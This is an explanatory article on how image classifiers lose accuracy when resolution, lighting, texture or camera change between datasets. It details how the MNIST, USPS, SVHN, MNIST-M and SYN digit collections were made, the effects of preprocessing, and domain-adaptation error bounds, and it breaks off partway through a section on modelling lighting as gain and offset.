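# How image classifiers degrade when resolution, lighting, texture or camera changes

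## What changes between two image collections

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A classifier that does well on one collection of images often does much worse on another that shows the same classes but differs in resolution, lighting, surface texture or camera.

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale scans of handwritten digits, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google's street photographs. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024) trained a small network on MNIST. It correctly labelled 98.8% of unseen MNIST digits but only 23.7% of SVHN digits, where random guessing would get about 10%. The researchers used 28×28 greyscale images from both collections, so neither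 image size nor colour explains the drop. Illegibility doesn't explain it either, since Netzer, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* that people read 98% of the house numbers correctly.

A loss like this may occur because the new images lack information the classifier needs, or because they contain enough information but the classifier never learned to use it. Better cameras help with the first problem and different training helps with the second, so it is useful to know how much of the loss each one causes.

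### Training, testing and the main kinds of model

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network classifies labelled images, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the difference between the network's answers and the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on held-out images, which come from the same collection but were not used in training.

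That test estimates accuracy on future images drawn the same way as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to draw new images the same way. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled web photographs in a thousand classes, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which random sampling explains only about one point with 10,000 images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original level. Nobody had deliberately changed the camera or the lighting, so part of any drop between collections may come from how people chose the pictures. Independently built collections can differ far more. In *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe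 an older experiment in which a person classifier scored 99.6% on its own collection and 11.8% on another.

Much of the evidence concerns convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, so they detect the same local pattern (an edge, a corner, a tuft of fur) wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* (Chintala and LeCun, 2012) contrasts convolutional networks with older systems, whose features people designed by hand. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes each patch's numbers with those of the others in proportions it computes from the patches. Distant parts of the image can therefore interact from the first layer.

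A vision-language model joins an image network, of either kind, to a text network. Training on captioned images teaches the two networks to produce similar numbers for an image and its caption. CLIP, a widely used example, was trained on about 400 million such pairs. These models can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training on the test dataset. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", convert the phrases and the image to numbers, and pick the class whose phrase best matches the image.

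### From a lit surface to a stored file

A surface reflects part of the light that falls on it, depending on its colour, relief and angle. The lens gathers this light and spreads each point of the scene into a small spot. The sensor measures the light that lands on each cell of a grid during the exposure, and adds random noise. Most colour sensors record one colour per cell, so the camera fills in the others (demosaicing). It also suppresses noise, corrects the colour balance and usually compresses the result as a JPEG. These steps leave artifacts in the image. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) reports that the choice of demosaicing or denoising method directly affects the final image's quality. Finally, whoever assembles the dataset crops the image and resizes it to suit the network.

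*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides this chain into environment, sensor and optics, in-camera processing and compression, and transfer. The four factors map to these stages as follows.

- *Illumination* is the strength, colour and direction of the light on the scene. It enters at the very start.
- *Texture* is the fine pattern of a surface, such as fur, brick or paper grain, as distinct from the object's outline. It also belongs to the scene, but any later stage can smooth it away.
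- *Resolution* is the fineness of the detail that the image separates. Distance, lens, sensor and resizing all limit it.
- *Capture modality* is the means by which the image came to exist: a flatbed scanner, a webcam, an SLR camera, an infrared sensor, a renderer. Changing it replaces most of the chain at once.

A change of camera usually changes several image properties at once. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues photographed the same office objects with an SLR and a webcam for *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*. The SLR images were 4288×2848 pixels with little noise, while the webcam images were 640×480 pixels with visible noise and colour errors.

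Lighting also affects the camera settings. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes how a photographer, or the camera's automatic mode, can compensate for a dim scene. Opening the lens wider leaves less of the scene in focus, a longer exposure blurs whatever moves, and raising the sensor's sensitivity (ISO) makes noise more visible. A photograph taken in a dark room may well have all three defects, none of which an experimenter reproduces by merely darkening a good photograph on a computer.

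Conversely, one visible defect can have several causes. Becker and colleagues use blur as their example. Poor focus blurs objects according to their distance, movement blurs them along a direction, and denoising software often smooths the whole frame evenly. A model that handles one kind of blur may still fail on another.

### Stored pixels and actual detail

A file's pixel count is a poor measure of resolution in the sense used here. To imitate low resolution, Pathak and colleagues shrink a photograph to as little as 16×16 pixels and then enlarge it, typically to the 224×224 the network expects. The enlarged image has 196 times as many pixels, but the software computes them all by blending the 256 pixels of the small version, which restores no lost detail. Ordinary datasets also contain enlarged images that aren't labeled as such. Netzer and colleagues report that digits in the original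 street photographs behind SVHN were 9 to 403 pixels tall, but the standard version of the dataset stores them all at 32×32.

Resizing an image leaves traces of its original size that a network can detect. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from, and it was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from resizing rather than from what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trained networks on the same task and then tested them on computer-generated textures with no content, resizing every image to 224×224 pixels. When the textures started at 100×100, a common size in one of the collections, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection. Textures that started at 640×640 went mostly to a different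 collection, in which that size is common. The researchers also tried shrinking every image to 112×112 before enlarging it, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. This is weaker evidence because the extra step also destroys real detail.

Cameras also leave traces in their images. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained networks, covering convolutional, transformer and vision-language models, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They masked 95% of each photograph, which removes nearly all clues to its subject, and tried to predict the camera's manufacturer from the network's internal numbers. Accuracy was above 20% for every vision-language model, compared with 11% for guessing. If most training images of one class came from one type of camera, the camera's trace can help a classifier recognize that class, but it can mislead the classifier once the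 cameras change.

### Terms for the shift and for the loss

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain | The collection a classifier trains on | MNIST, for the digit reader above |
| Target domain | The different collection that then tests it | SVHN, for the same reader |
| Distribution shift | Any difference in the statistical make-up of source and target images or labels | House numbers have cluttered backgrounds; MNIST digits have plain ones |
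| Covariate shift | The images change, but the correct label for a given image does not | Mugs in daylight, then mugs in lamplight |
| Label shift | A change in how common each class is | Foxes in 5% of the source photographs and 30% of the target ones |
| In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on held-out source images | 98.8% for the digit reader |
| Source-only accuracy | Accuracy on the target after training on the source alone | 23.7% for the digit reader |
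| Chance level | Accuracy of uniform guessing, 1/C with C classes | 10% for ten digits |
| Relative accuracy | Accuracy under the shift divided by accuracy without it | 23.7 / 98.8, or 24% |

A domain is a joint probability distribution over images x and labels y. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives changes in brightness and contrast as an example of covariate shift, and adds concept shift, in which the definition of a label changes. Zhou and colleagues instead use "label shift" to mean that the target domain has different classes. The covariate-shift assumption suits lighting well, since dimming the light on a mug doesn't change its label. It holds less well at very low resolution, where the same grey smear could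 have come from a 3 or an 8.

Relative accuracy makes models with different full-resolution accuracy comparable, but it is misleading when that accuracy is near chance. Pathak and colleagues describe a model that identified 2.7% of aircraft correctly at full resolution and 1% at 16×16, in a dataset where guessing gets 1%. Its relative accuracy of 37% is among the highest for that dataset, even though the model recognised hardly any aircraft at full resolution. The researchers correct for this by multiplying relative accuracy by 1 − exp(−200·E²), where E is full-resolution accuracy minus the chance level. For this model E is 0.017, so the score drops from 37% to about 2%.

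### Splitting a loss with matched training

An experimenter can find out how much of a performance drop was avoidable by training a second model on images like those in the target collection and testing it on the same target images. This is called matched training. The part of the drop that it removes is *mismatch loss*, and the part that remains is *information loss*.

Suppose a road sign classifier scores 96% on sharp photographs and 60% on blurred ones. A second model, trained on blurred photographs, scores 88% on the blurred ones. Of the 36 points the first classifier lost, 28 are mismatch loss, because the blurred images contained enough information for the second model to reach 88%. The other 8 count as information loss.

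Real experiments have produced the same pattern. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) took a network trained only on sharp images and trained it further on a mix of blurred and sharp ones. Three passes through the data recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur. In the opening digit example, the small network that Choi and colleagues used reached 86.9% accuracy on house numbers when they trained it on house numbers, so most of the original failure came from the mismatch between training and test images.

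The remaining 12 or so points in that case are harder to interpret. Chintala and LeCun reached 95.1% on SVHN with a more elaborate convolutional network, so part of the remainder came from the small network's limits. The loss that remains after matched training is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the missing information. Some information is missing, though. Netzer and colleagues tried to read by eye, at the original resolution, digits that their best program had misread. They got every digit taller than 75 pixels right, but only 82% of those up to 25 pixels tall.

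The target may also be harder for reasons unrelated to image quality. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts found in real applications, gives the example of wheat fields where plants grow close together. The wheat heads there are harder to pick out, so even a model trained in those fields would score lower. *WILDS* therefore recommends, where possible, training one model on source images and another on the same number of target images, then testing both on the same target images. None of its datasets had enough target images for this, so the second model was often trained on a mixture of source and target images. That can understate what training on target images alone would achieve, and so overstate the information loss.

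### What each kind of evidence can isolate

Formal bounds limit how large a loss can get under certain assumptions, but those assumptions are usually hard to check. Tests between existing datasets measure losses on real images, but nearly everything about the images changes at once. When Saenko and colleagues moved an object classifier from one domain to another, its accuracy fell from 54% to 20%. They list changes in camera, resolution, lighting, background, viewpoint and processing as typical causes.

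Digital edits let researchers compare each image with an altered copy of itself, which isolates one effect and makes it easy to train a classifier on the same alteration. But an edit starts from a finished photograph, so it cannot restore information the camera lost. The stated strength of an edit is also unreliable. Becker and colleagues show that "Gaussian blur" at a given severity level differs between software programs. With rendered scenes, an experimenter can change the light or the exposure itself, but the results are only as realistic as the renderer's imitation of real optics.

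Re-photographing prints or screens introduces the effects of a real lens and sensor, but also side effects of the set-up. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed images under five light levels. With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 53.9%. Printing the same pictures larger raised it to 86.3% with no change to the lights or camera settings, so a benchmark meant to measure the effect of lighting could easily have measured the effect of print size instead.

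Field data from hospitals or wildlife cameras show the losses that users actually experience, but there too, equipment, place and the mix of classes tend to change together. Some attempts to repair these losses use target images, usually without labels (domain adaptation), and others train for unseen targets (domain generalisation). If either approach restores accuracy on unaltered target images, those images contained enough information to classify them. A failed repair is much weaker evidence that the information was missing, because a better repair may exist.

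## How the digit datasets were made and how they differ

Research on shifts between image collections often starts with digits, because several digit datasets share the same ten classes and their small images make training quick. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) still uses MNIST, SVHN and USPS (digits from American envelopes) to test a new method. Researchers often add two artificial sets, MNIST-M and SYN. How people made these datasets affects what an experiment on a pair of them can reveal.

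### USPS: digits from envelopes

Papers that use USPS, such as *Generate To Adapt* (Sankaranarayanan, Balaji and colleagues, 2017), usually credit it to *A database for handwritten text recognition research* (Hull, 1994), which is probably not quite right. Hull describes a larger collection of city names, state names, ZIP codes and some 50,000 separate characters. The 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits that people download as USPS already appear in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, around 1990). The two collections seem to be related, since *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2007) traces the digits to CEDAR, the research centre in Buffalo where Hull worked. But Hull's scanning details (300 pixels per inch, 256 shades of grey) may not apply to the USPS digits.

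The USPS digits come from handwritten ZIP codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo post office. Postal Service contractors scanned the mail, reduced the scans to pure black and white, found the ZIP codes and cut them into single digits, typically about 40 by 60 pixels. Le Cun and colleagues then removed stray marks and shrank each digit to fit a 16×16 grid without changing its proportions. Each new pixel covers several old ones, and where those are a mix of black and white, the new pixel is grey. Its shade depends on how much of it the ink covered, and hardly at all on the light in the scanner or the darkness of the pen.

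The cutting step often failed. Many of the ambiguous digits in the set are fragments, especially 5s that had lost a stroke.

### MNIST: digits from forms

MNIST began with digits collected by NIST, the US standards agency. Census Bureau employees wrote digits in the boxes of a form and were told not to let the digits touch. NIST scanned the forms in black and white at 300 pixels per inch. For a competition, NIST then used the same process to collect test digits from high-school students. Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, report that accuracy fell significantly because most of the competing systems had trained on the employees' neater writing.

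In MNIST, the training and test sets each mix the two groups about equally, which removes this shift. No writer appears in both sets. Each set originally had 60,000 images, but the MNIST release included only 10,000 of the test images.

Their exact processing steps were lost, but Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them closely in *Cold Case* by matching the MNIST images to the NIST originals. The originals are 128×128 black-and-white images. The MNIST software cropped each digit, shrank it to fit a 20×20 box, and placed it in a 28×28 frame with its centre of mass in the middle. A rounding error put the average digit half a pixel off centre. Yadav and Bottou found that networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. By the definitions above, this is pure mismatch loss, because moving a digit by half a pixel removes no information about which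 digit it is.

### SVHN: digits from street photographs

Netzer and colleagues ran a house-number detector over Street View photographs from cities in several countries. They set it to accept even doubtful detections so that the dataset would include signs that were harder to detect. As a result, 99% of the patches it proposed were not house numbers, and paid online workers discarded these before marking and transcribing the digits in the rest.

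To make the standard version, the researchers widened the box around each digit into a square and resized it to a 32×32-pixel colour image. This avoids stretching the digit, but because digits are usually taller than they are wide, the square often includes part of a neighbouring digit. Stanford's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* warns of these distracting digits at the sides. The median digit was 28 pixels tall in the original photograph, so more than half of the stored digits were enlarged, some slightly and others a lot.

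SVHN has 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 "extra" training images. The extra images are easier because the researchers collected them with a much stricter detector setting, which missed about half of the signs the looser setting had found. Training on them therefore changes the source domain as well as enlarging it.

### MNIST-M and SYN: artificial digits

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced both artificial sets in their 2015 paper *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They made MNIST-M by blending each MNIST digit with a random patch from a colour photograph. In each colour channel, the new pixel value is the absolute difference |d − p|, where d is the digit's brightness and p is the photograph's, both from 0 to 1. The photograph is unchanged outside the stroke, where d is 0, and becomes its negative, 1 − p, inside the stroke, where d is 1.

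The contrast between the stroke and its surroundings is therefore |1 − 2p|. The stroke is light (0.8) over a dark part of the photograph (p = 0.2), dark (0.2) over a bright part (p = 0.8), and invisible over mid-grey (p = 0.5). So besides adding texture and colour, MNIST-M flips the stroke's polarity from place to place and erases pieces of it.

SYN contains digits rendered from computer fonts. Ganin and Lempitsky varied the position, rotation, colours and blur by hand to imitate SVHN, and rendered numbers of one to three digits so that neighbouring digits would appear. They say the biggest remaining difference from SVHN is the structured clutter behind real house numbers.

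### The five datasets factor by factor

In the table, polarity means whether the stored digit is lighter or darker than its background. The original USPS and MNIST digits are dark ink on light paper, but both datasets store ink as high pixel values, so the digits appear white on black.

| | USPS | MNIST | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training / test images | 7,291 / 2,007 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 73,257 / 26,032 (+531,131 extra) | about 59,000 / 9,000 | about 479,000 / 9,600 |
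| Stored resolution | 16×16 | 28×28 | 32×32 | 28×28 | 32×32 |
| Effective detail | Digit at most 16 pixels tall, from about 60 | Digit at most 20 pixels tall, from a 128×128 scan | Very uneven; originals 9 to 403 pixels tall | As MNIST, with gaps in strokes | Sharp rendering, then varying blur |
| Lighting | Removed by black-and-white conversion | Removed by black-and-white conversion | Uncontrolled outdoor light | Only what the photo patch contains | Not simulated |
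| Background texture | None | None | Walls, plates, shadows | Photo patches | Mostly plain |
| Colour | Grey | Grey | Colour | Colour | Colour |
| Polarity | Light on dark | Light on dark | Both | Both, often within one digit | Both |
| Writing | Handwriting | Handwriting | Mostly print | Handwriting | Print |
| Framing | Digit fills the frame | 20×20 box, centred by mass | Square around the digit's box | As MNIST | Position and angle vary |
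| Neighbouring digits | Rare, from bad cuts | None | Common | None | Common |
| Commonest and rarest training class | 0 (16.4%), 8 (7.4%) | 1 (11.2%), 5 (9.0%) | 1 (18.9%), 9 (6.4%) | Close to MNIST | Set by the generating program |

No two datasets differ in only one row of the table. MNIST and MNIST-M come closest to a controlled comparison, because they have the same handwriting and framing and differ only in the blending. But blending changes colour, polarity and contrast as well as texture, so a drop in accuracy between them can't be attributed to texture alone. MNIST and USPS both have handwritten digits on plain backgrounds with the same polarity, and differ mainly in resolution, framing, writers and class frequencies. SYN and SVHN both show printed digits with neighbouring digits, and differ mainly in that SYN is rendered and SVHN is photographed. MNIST and SVHN differ in nearly every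 row.

Class frequencies also affect how to read a score. In the standard SVHN test set, 5,099 of the 26,032 digits are 1s, probably because house numbers start from 1 on most streets. A program that always answered "1" would be right 19.6% of the time, not far below the 23.7% that the MNIST-trained network scored on house numbers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves that differences in class frequencies between domains can also cause errors in repair methods that make a network's internal numbers similar across those domains.

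### How preprocessing adds and removes differences

A network usually expects images of one size with a fixed number of colour channels, so experimenters have to convert the datasets before testing. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues resized every digit image to 32×32 and scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The scaling is harmless, and it is necessary because USPS files use values from −1 to 1 while MNIST files use 0 to 255. Without it, the same black background would reach the network as two different numbers.

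Resizing MNIST and USPS images to 32×32 gives them the same dimensions but increases the difference in digit height. An MNIST digit fills at most 20 of its 28 rows, so it becomes about 23 pixels tall, while a USPS digit with no margin grows to the full 32. The MNIST digit was 25% taller in the original files, but after resizing the USPS digit is 40% taller.

Padding, which means adding blank pixels around an image, does not change the digit's size. Le Cun and colleagues placed their 16×16 digits in a blank 28×28 field to keep the network's filters from running off the edge. A USPS digit padded this way is 16 pixels tall, compared with 20 for MNIST. Enlarging it to 20×20 and then adding four blank pixels on each side gives a closer match. The centring still differs slightly because MNIST centres digits by mass. A 7, for example, has most of its ink near the top, so it sits lower in an MNIST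 frame than it would with simple padding.

Converting SVHN to grey removes colour as a difference, but it can also make the digit invisible. The usual formula is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which turns both a red digit with values (200, 0, 0) and a green plate with values (0, 102, 0) into a grey of about 60. Copying each grey MNIST image into three channels instead loses no information, but the three channels are identical. Those of a street photograph almost never are, so a network can still tell the domains apart by colour.

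SVHN can also be converted to black and white to make it more like the scanned sets. Netzer and colleagues tested features that need this step and got 63.3% accuracy on SVHN, against 90.6% for their best learned features, which used the grey images. The features also differed in other ways, so the conversion may not explain the whole gap, but the researchers report that it typically failed to separate the characters from their backgrounds. It works on ink and paper because their brightness barely overlaps, whereas a shadow across a house number can be darker than the number itself.

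Some experiments between MNIST and USPS use all the training images, while others sample 2,000 from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS. In tests by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, source-only accuracy on USPS was 79.1% with all the images and 75.2% with the samples, so results from the two protocols aren't directly comparable.

### A two-pixel stroke on the USPS grid

Suppose an MNIST digit 20 pixels tall has a vertical stroke two pixels wide, at full brightness, in the 14th and 15th columns of the frame. To put it on the 16×16 grid of USPS, an experimenter uses software that sets each new pixel to the average of the area it covers.

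If the experimenter resizes the whole frame, 28 columns become 16, and each new pixel is as wide as 1.75 old ones. The two-pixel stroke shrinks to 2 × 16/28, or 1.14 pixels, wide. It happens to straddle two new pixels, covering one old column's width in each, so both get a brightness of 1/1.75, or 57%. The digit is 11.4 pixels tall, with a blank margin of more than two pixels above and below.

If the experimenter first crops the blank margin, 20 columns become 16, so each new pixel is as wide as 1.25 old ones. The stroke is 2 × 16/20 = 1.6 pixels wide, and the same two columns come out at 80%. The digit is 16 pixels tall and fills the grid.

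| | Digit height | Stroke width | Brightness of the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNIST image | 20 | 2 | 100%, 100% |
| Resized with the margin | 11.4 | 1.14 | 57%, 57% |
| Resized after cropping | 16 | 1.6 | 80%, 80% |

Cropping MNIST images to the digit before resizing them imitates USPS better than resizing them with the margin. Suppose a digit is 60 pixels tall with a pen stroke 6 pixels wide. The MNIST process would shrink it to 20 pixels with a stroke of 2, and the USPS process to 16 pixels with a stroke of 1.6. Cropping the MNIST version and resizing it to 16 pixels gives the same stroke width as USPS. Resizing with the margin makes the digit smaller, thinner and fainter than the USPS process would, and needlessly loses detail because nearly half of the 256 available pixels are blank. The crop should follow the digit's outline, since centring by mass can push part of a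 digit outside the central 20×20 square.

The exact position of the stroke also matters. If the uncropped stroke were one column further right, it would produce one column at 100% and one at 14%. The same kind of sensitivity made half a pixel matter in MNIST.

### How well people read the digits, and how many labels are wrong

Chaaban and Scheessele showed the 2,007 USPS test digits to four students, one at a time on a screen. The students misread 2.37% of them, not counting four digits with wrong labels. An earlier study had found an error rate of 2.5%. Another found 1.51%, but its participants saw about 120 digits on each sheet and could compare a doubtful one with the rest.

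The number of wrong labels in USPS is less certain than those four suggest. The network of Le Cun and colleagues misclassified 3.4% (about 92) of 2,707 test images, 700 of which were printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, and the researchers blamed wrong labels for about a quarter of them, or some 23. Someone may have corrected labels before the files spread, or the researchers may have been quicker to call a badly cut digit mislabelled.

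Netzer and colleagues judged that computers had essentially reached human accuracy on MNIST by 2011. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that the best accuracy has since reached 99.87%, which leaves 13 disagreements with the labels in 10,000 images. Wrong labels must therefore be rare in MNIST, unless the best models have learned to reproduce them. They are more common in other test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten popular test sets.

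Human accuracy is similar on USPS (97.6%) and SVHN (98.0%), but only the USPS score was measured on the shrunken images. The students saw the stored 16×16 USPS images, so their score reflects any detail lost in shrinking. If a classifier scores far below 97.6% on USPS, the coarse grid can't explain most of its errors. The SVHN readers saw crops at the original resolution, so their score doesn't directly measure how legible the 32×32 versions are, and it is an even weaker guide to the 28×28 grey versions used in some experiments. The loss of legibility is probably small for the typical digit, which was only 28 pixels tall in the original image, but greater for digits that stood out from their background mainly by colour.

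## What theory says about the loss of accuracy

People can read nearly all the digits in USPS and SVHN, but their accuracy doesn't show how badly a particular classifier might do. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones, sets limits on the classifier's error. These limits apply to any kind of shift, so they don't distinguish a change in lighting from a change in resolution. Building a separate small model of each factor helps to tell their effects apart.

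### An upper limit on the target error

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known limit, for problems with two classes. They start from a fixed set of classifiers H, such as all the networks that one design can produce with different weights. Every classifier h in H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

- *Source error* is the share of source images that h gets wrong. A developer can estimate it on held-out images.
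- *d* is a distance between the domains. Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The largest gap that any pair produces is d/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Its definition involves no labels.
- *λ* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can reach.

To prove the formula, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On a target image, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on the target than on the source. On a source image, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates gives the formula. When a developer estimates d from a finite sample, the limit gains a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

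The distance d measures how well classifiers built from H can tell the domains apart. Any pair of classifiers can act as a domain detector that labels an image "target" whenever the two disagree. The more their rate of disagreement differs between the domains, the better the detector. In practice, researchers estimate the distance by training a classifier to separate source images from target images. If it is right 95% of the time on an equal mix, d/2 is at least 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.90.

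These terms correspond only roughly to information loss and mismatch loss. If the target images lack necessary information, every classifier makes errors on them, so λ must be large. If λ is near zero, some classifier in H is accurate on both domains, and any large loss comes from training that failed to find it. But λ can also be large when the images are clear, because H may contain no classifier that is accurate on both domains.

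### Why the limit rarely predicts a score

MNIST digits have black corners and house numbers usually don't, so even a crude detector separates the two collections almost perfectly. That puts d/2 close to 1 and the limit on the error close to 100%, which is uninformative because no classifier's error can exceed 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the same happens whenever two domains are easy to tell apart. They add that the limit has to cover every classifier in H and the worst possible target labels, whereas a developer cares about one classifier and labels that weren't chosen to make it fail.

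The terms are also hard to calculate. Finding λ requires target labels, and finding d exactly would mean searching all pairs of neural networks for the largest gap, which is not feasible. A trained domain detector gives only a lower estimate of d, but a guaranteed limit requires an upper estimate.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the formula's main ideas on product reviews, which a classifier had to label as favourable or unfavourable. They did not expect the formula to predict scores, and for two of the source domains, books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5. But more distant source domains led to higher target error, so the distance can help a developer choose between sources.

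Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 published limits of this kind in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, and report that none of the original papers had calculated its limit in full. They calculated four limits, including two they had adapted themselves, on X-rays and on a mix of the digit datasets MNIST and MNIST-M. In the digit test, the networks only had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. MNIST-M images made up 1/12 of the source images of 0, 2/12 of the 1s, and so on up to 10/12 of the 9s, and the target contained the remaining images.

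This shift is mild, because no kind of image is more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source, but all four limits were above 100% error. Much of the excess came from the terms that allow for finite training data, which would be large even without a shift. The researchers got useful limits by using part of the training data to choose the starting point of the calculation. Their best fully computable limit also requires overlap, meaning that any image that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Overlap fails if, for example, the source is MNIST and the target includes photographs of house numbers, which could never occur in MNIST.

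Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter limit by considering only the classifier in use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on target images. If the two disagree only slightly more on target images than on source images, the first classifier's error on the target is probably low. This assumes that, from source to target, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic.

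Across 11 image benchmarks, the limit held in 98.9% of tests on classifiers whose training had not deliberately made the domains look alike. It differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four rival methods that only estimate the error came within 7 to 11 points, but underestimated it in 70% to 88% of tests. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic's training can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. The paper's corrected version found more disagreement in almost 80% of the settings tested, so the original limits may be somewhat too optimistic.

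### When matching the domains forces errors

When a large distance between the domains makes the limit useless, one common repair is to reduce the distance by making a network's features (the internal numbers it computes from an image) similar in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of repair can cause errors when class frequencies differ between the domains.

Suppose foxes appear in 5% of the source photographs and 30% of the target ones, and the only other class is dogs. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of photographs as foxes in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source labels 5% as foxes, so it misses at least 25 of the 30 foxes in every 100 target photographs. Labelling more photographs as foxes could reduce the target errors but would add source errors, and the two error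 rates always sum to at least 25%. If the feature distributions were allowed to differ, a classifier could in principle be perfect on both domains.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers features that match only partly:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (D_labels − D_features)²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. D_labels is the distance between the class frequencies, and D_features is the distance between the features. The theorem applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. For the foxes, D_labels is 0.29. If the features match perfectly, D_features is 0 and the combined error is at least ½ × 0.29², or about 4%. The simple count gave 25%, so the theorem's minimum can be far below the true minimum.

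Matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. Source values are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and belong to class 1 above −0.5. Target values are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and belong to class 1 below 1.5. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every value in both domains correctly. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value makes the domains match perfectly, with both spread evenly from 0 to 1, but class 1 is then the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that is right about a value in one domain is now wrong about it in the other, so λ has risen from 0 to 1.

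The researchers then trained networks with feature matching on four transfers among MNIST, USPS and SVHN, with every image converted to 16×16 greyscale. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. One would expect this from the theorem, but another kind of overtraining could produce the same curve. The effect was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, which made its class frequencies much less like those of USPS.

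Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the explanation more directly in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They estimated how common each class was in the target and weighted the source images accordingly before matching. The table gives the best accuracy on USPS reached during training, for networks whose only labelled digits came from MNIST.

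| Training method | Full MNIST | 70% of digits 0–4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Matching | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| Matching with class weights | 93.3% | 91.8% |

Removing the digits lowered accuracy by 3 points without matching and by almost 12 with it, but by less than 2 once the weights corrected the class frequencies. The weights also eliminated the late fall in accuracy. Differences in class frequency therefore seem to cause much of the harm from matching. They can't explain why an ordinary MNIST network fails on house numbers, since that network was trained without matching.

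### Light as gain and offset

The simplest model of a lighting change is x′ = ax + c, where x is a pixel's old brightness and x′ its new one. The gain a represents the strength of the light, and the offset c represents light that adds equally to every pixel, such as haze or glare.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses class A if the sum is positive. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might have weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of −1.5.

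| Light | Pixels | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 | A |
| Half as strong (a = 0.5, c = 0) | 0.4, 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 | B |
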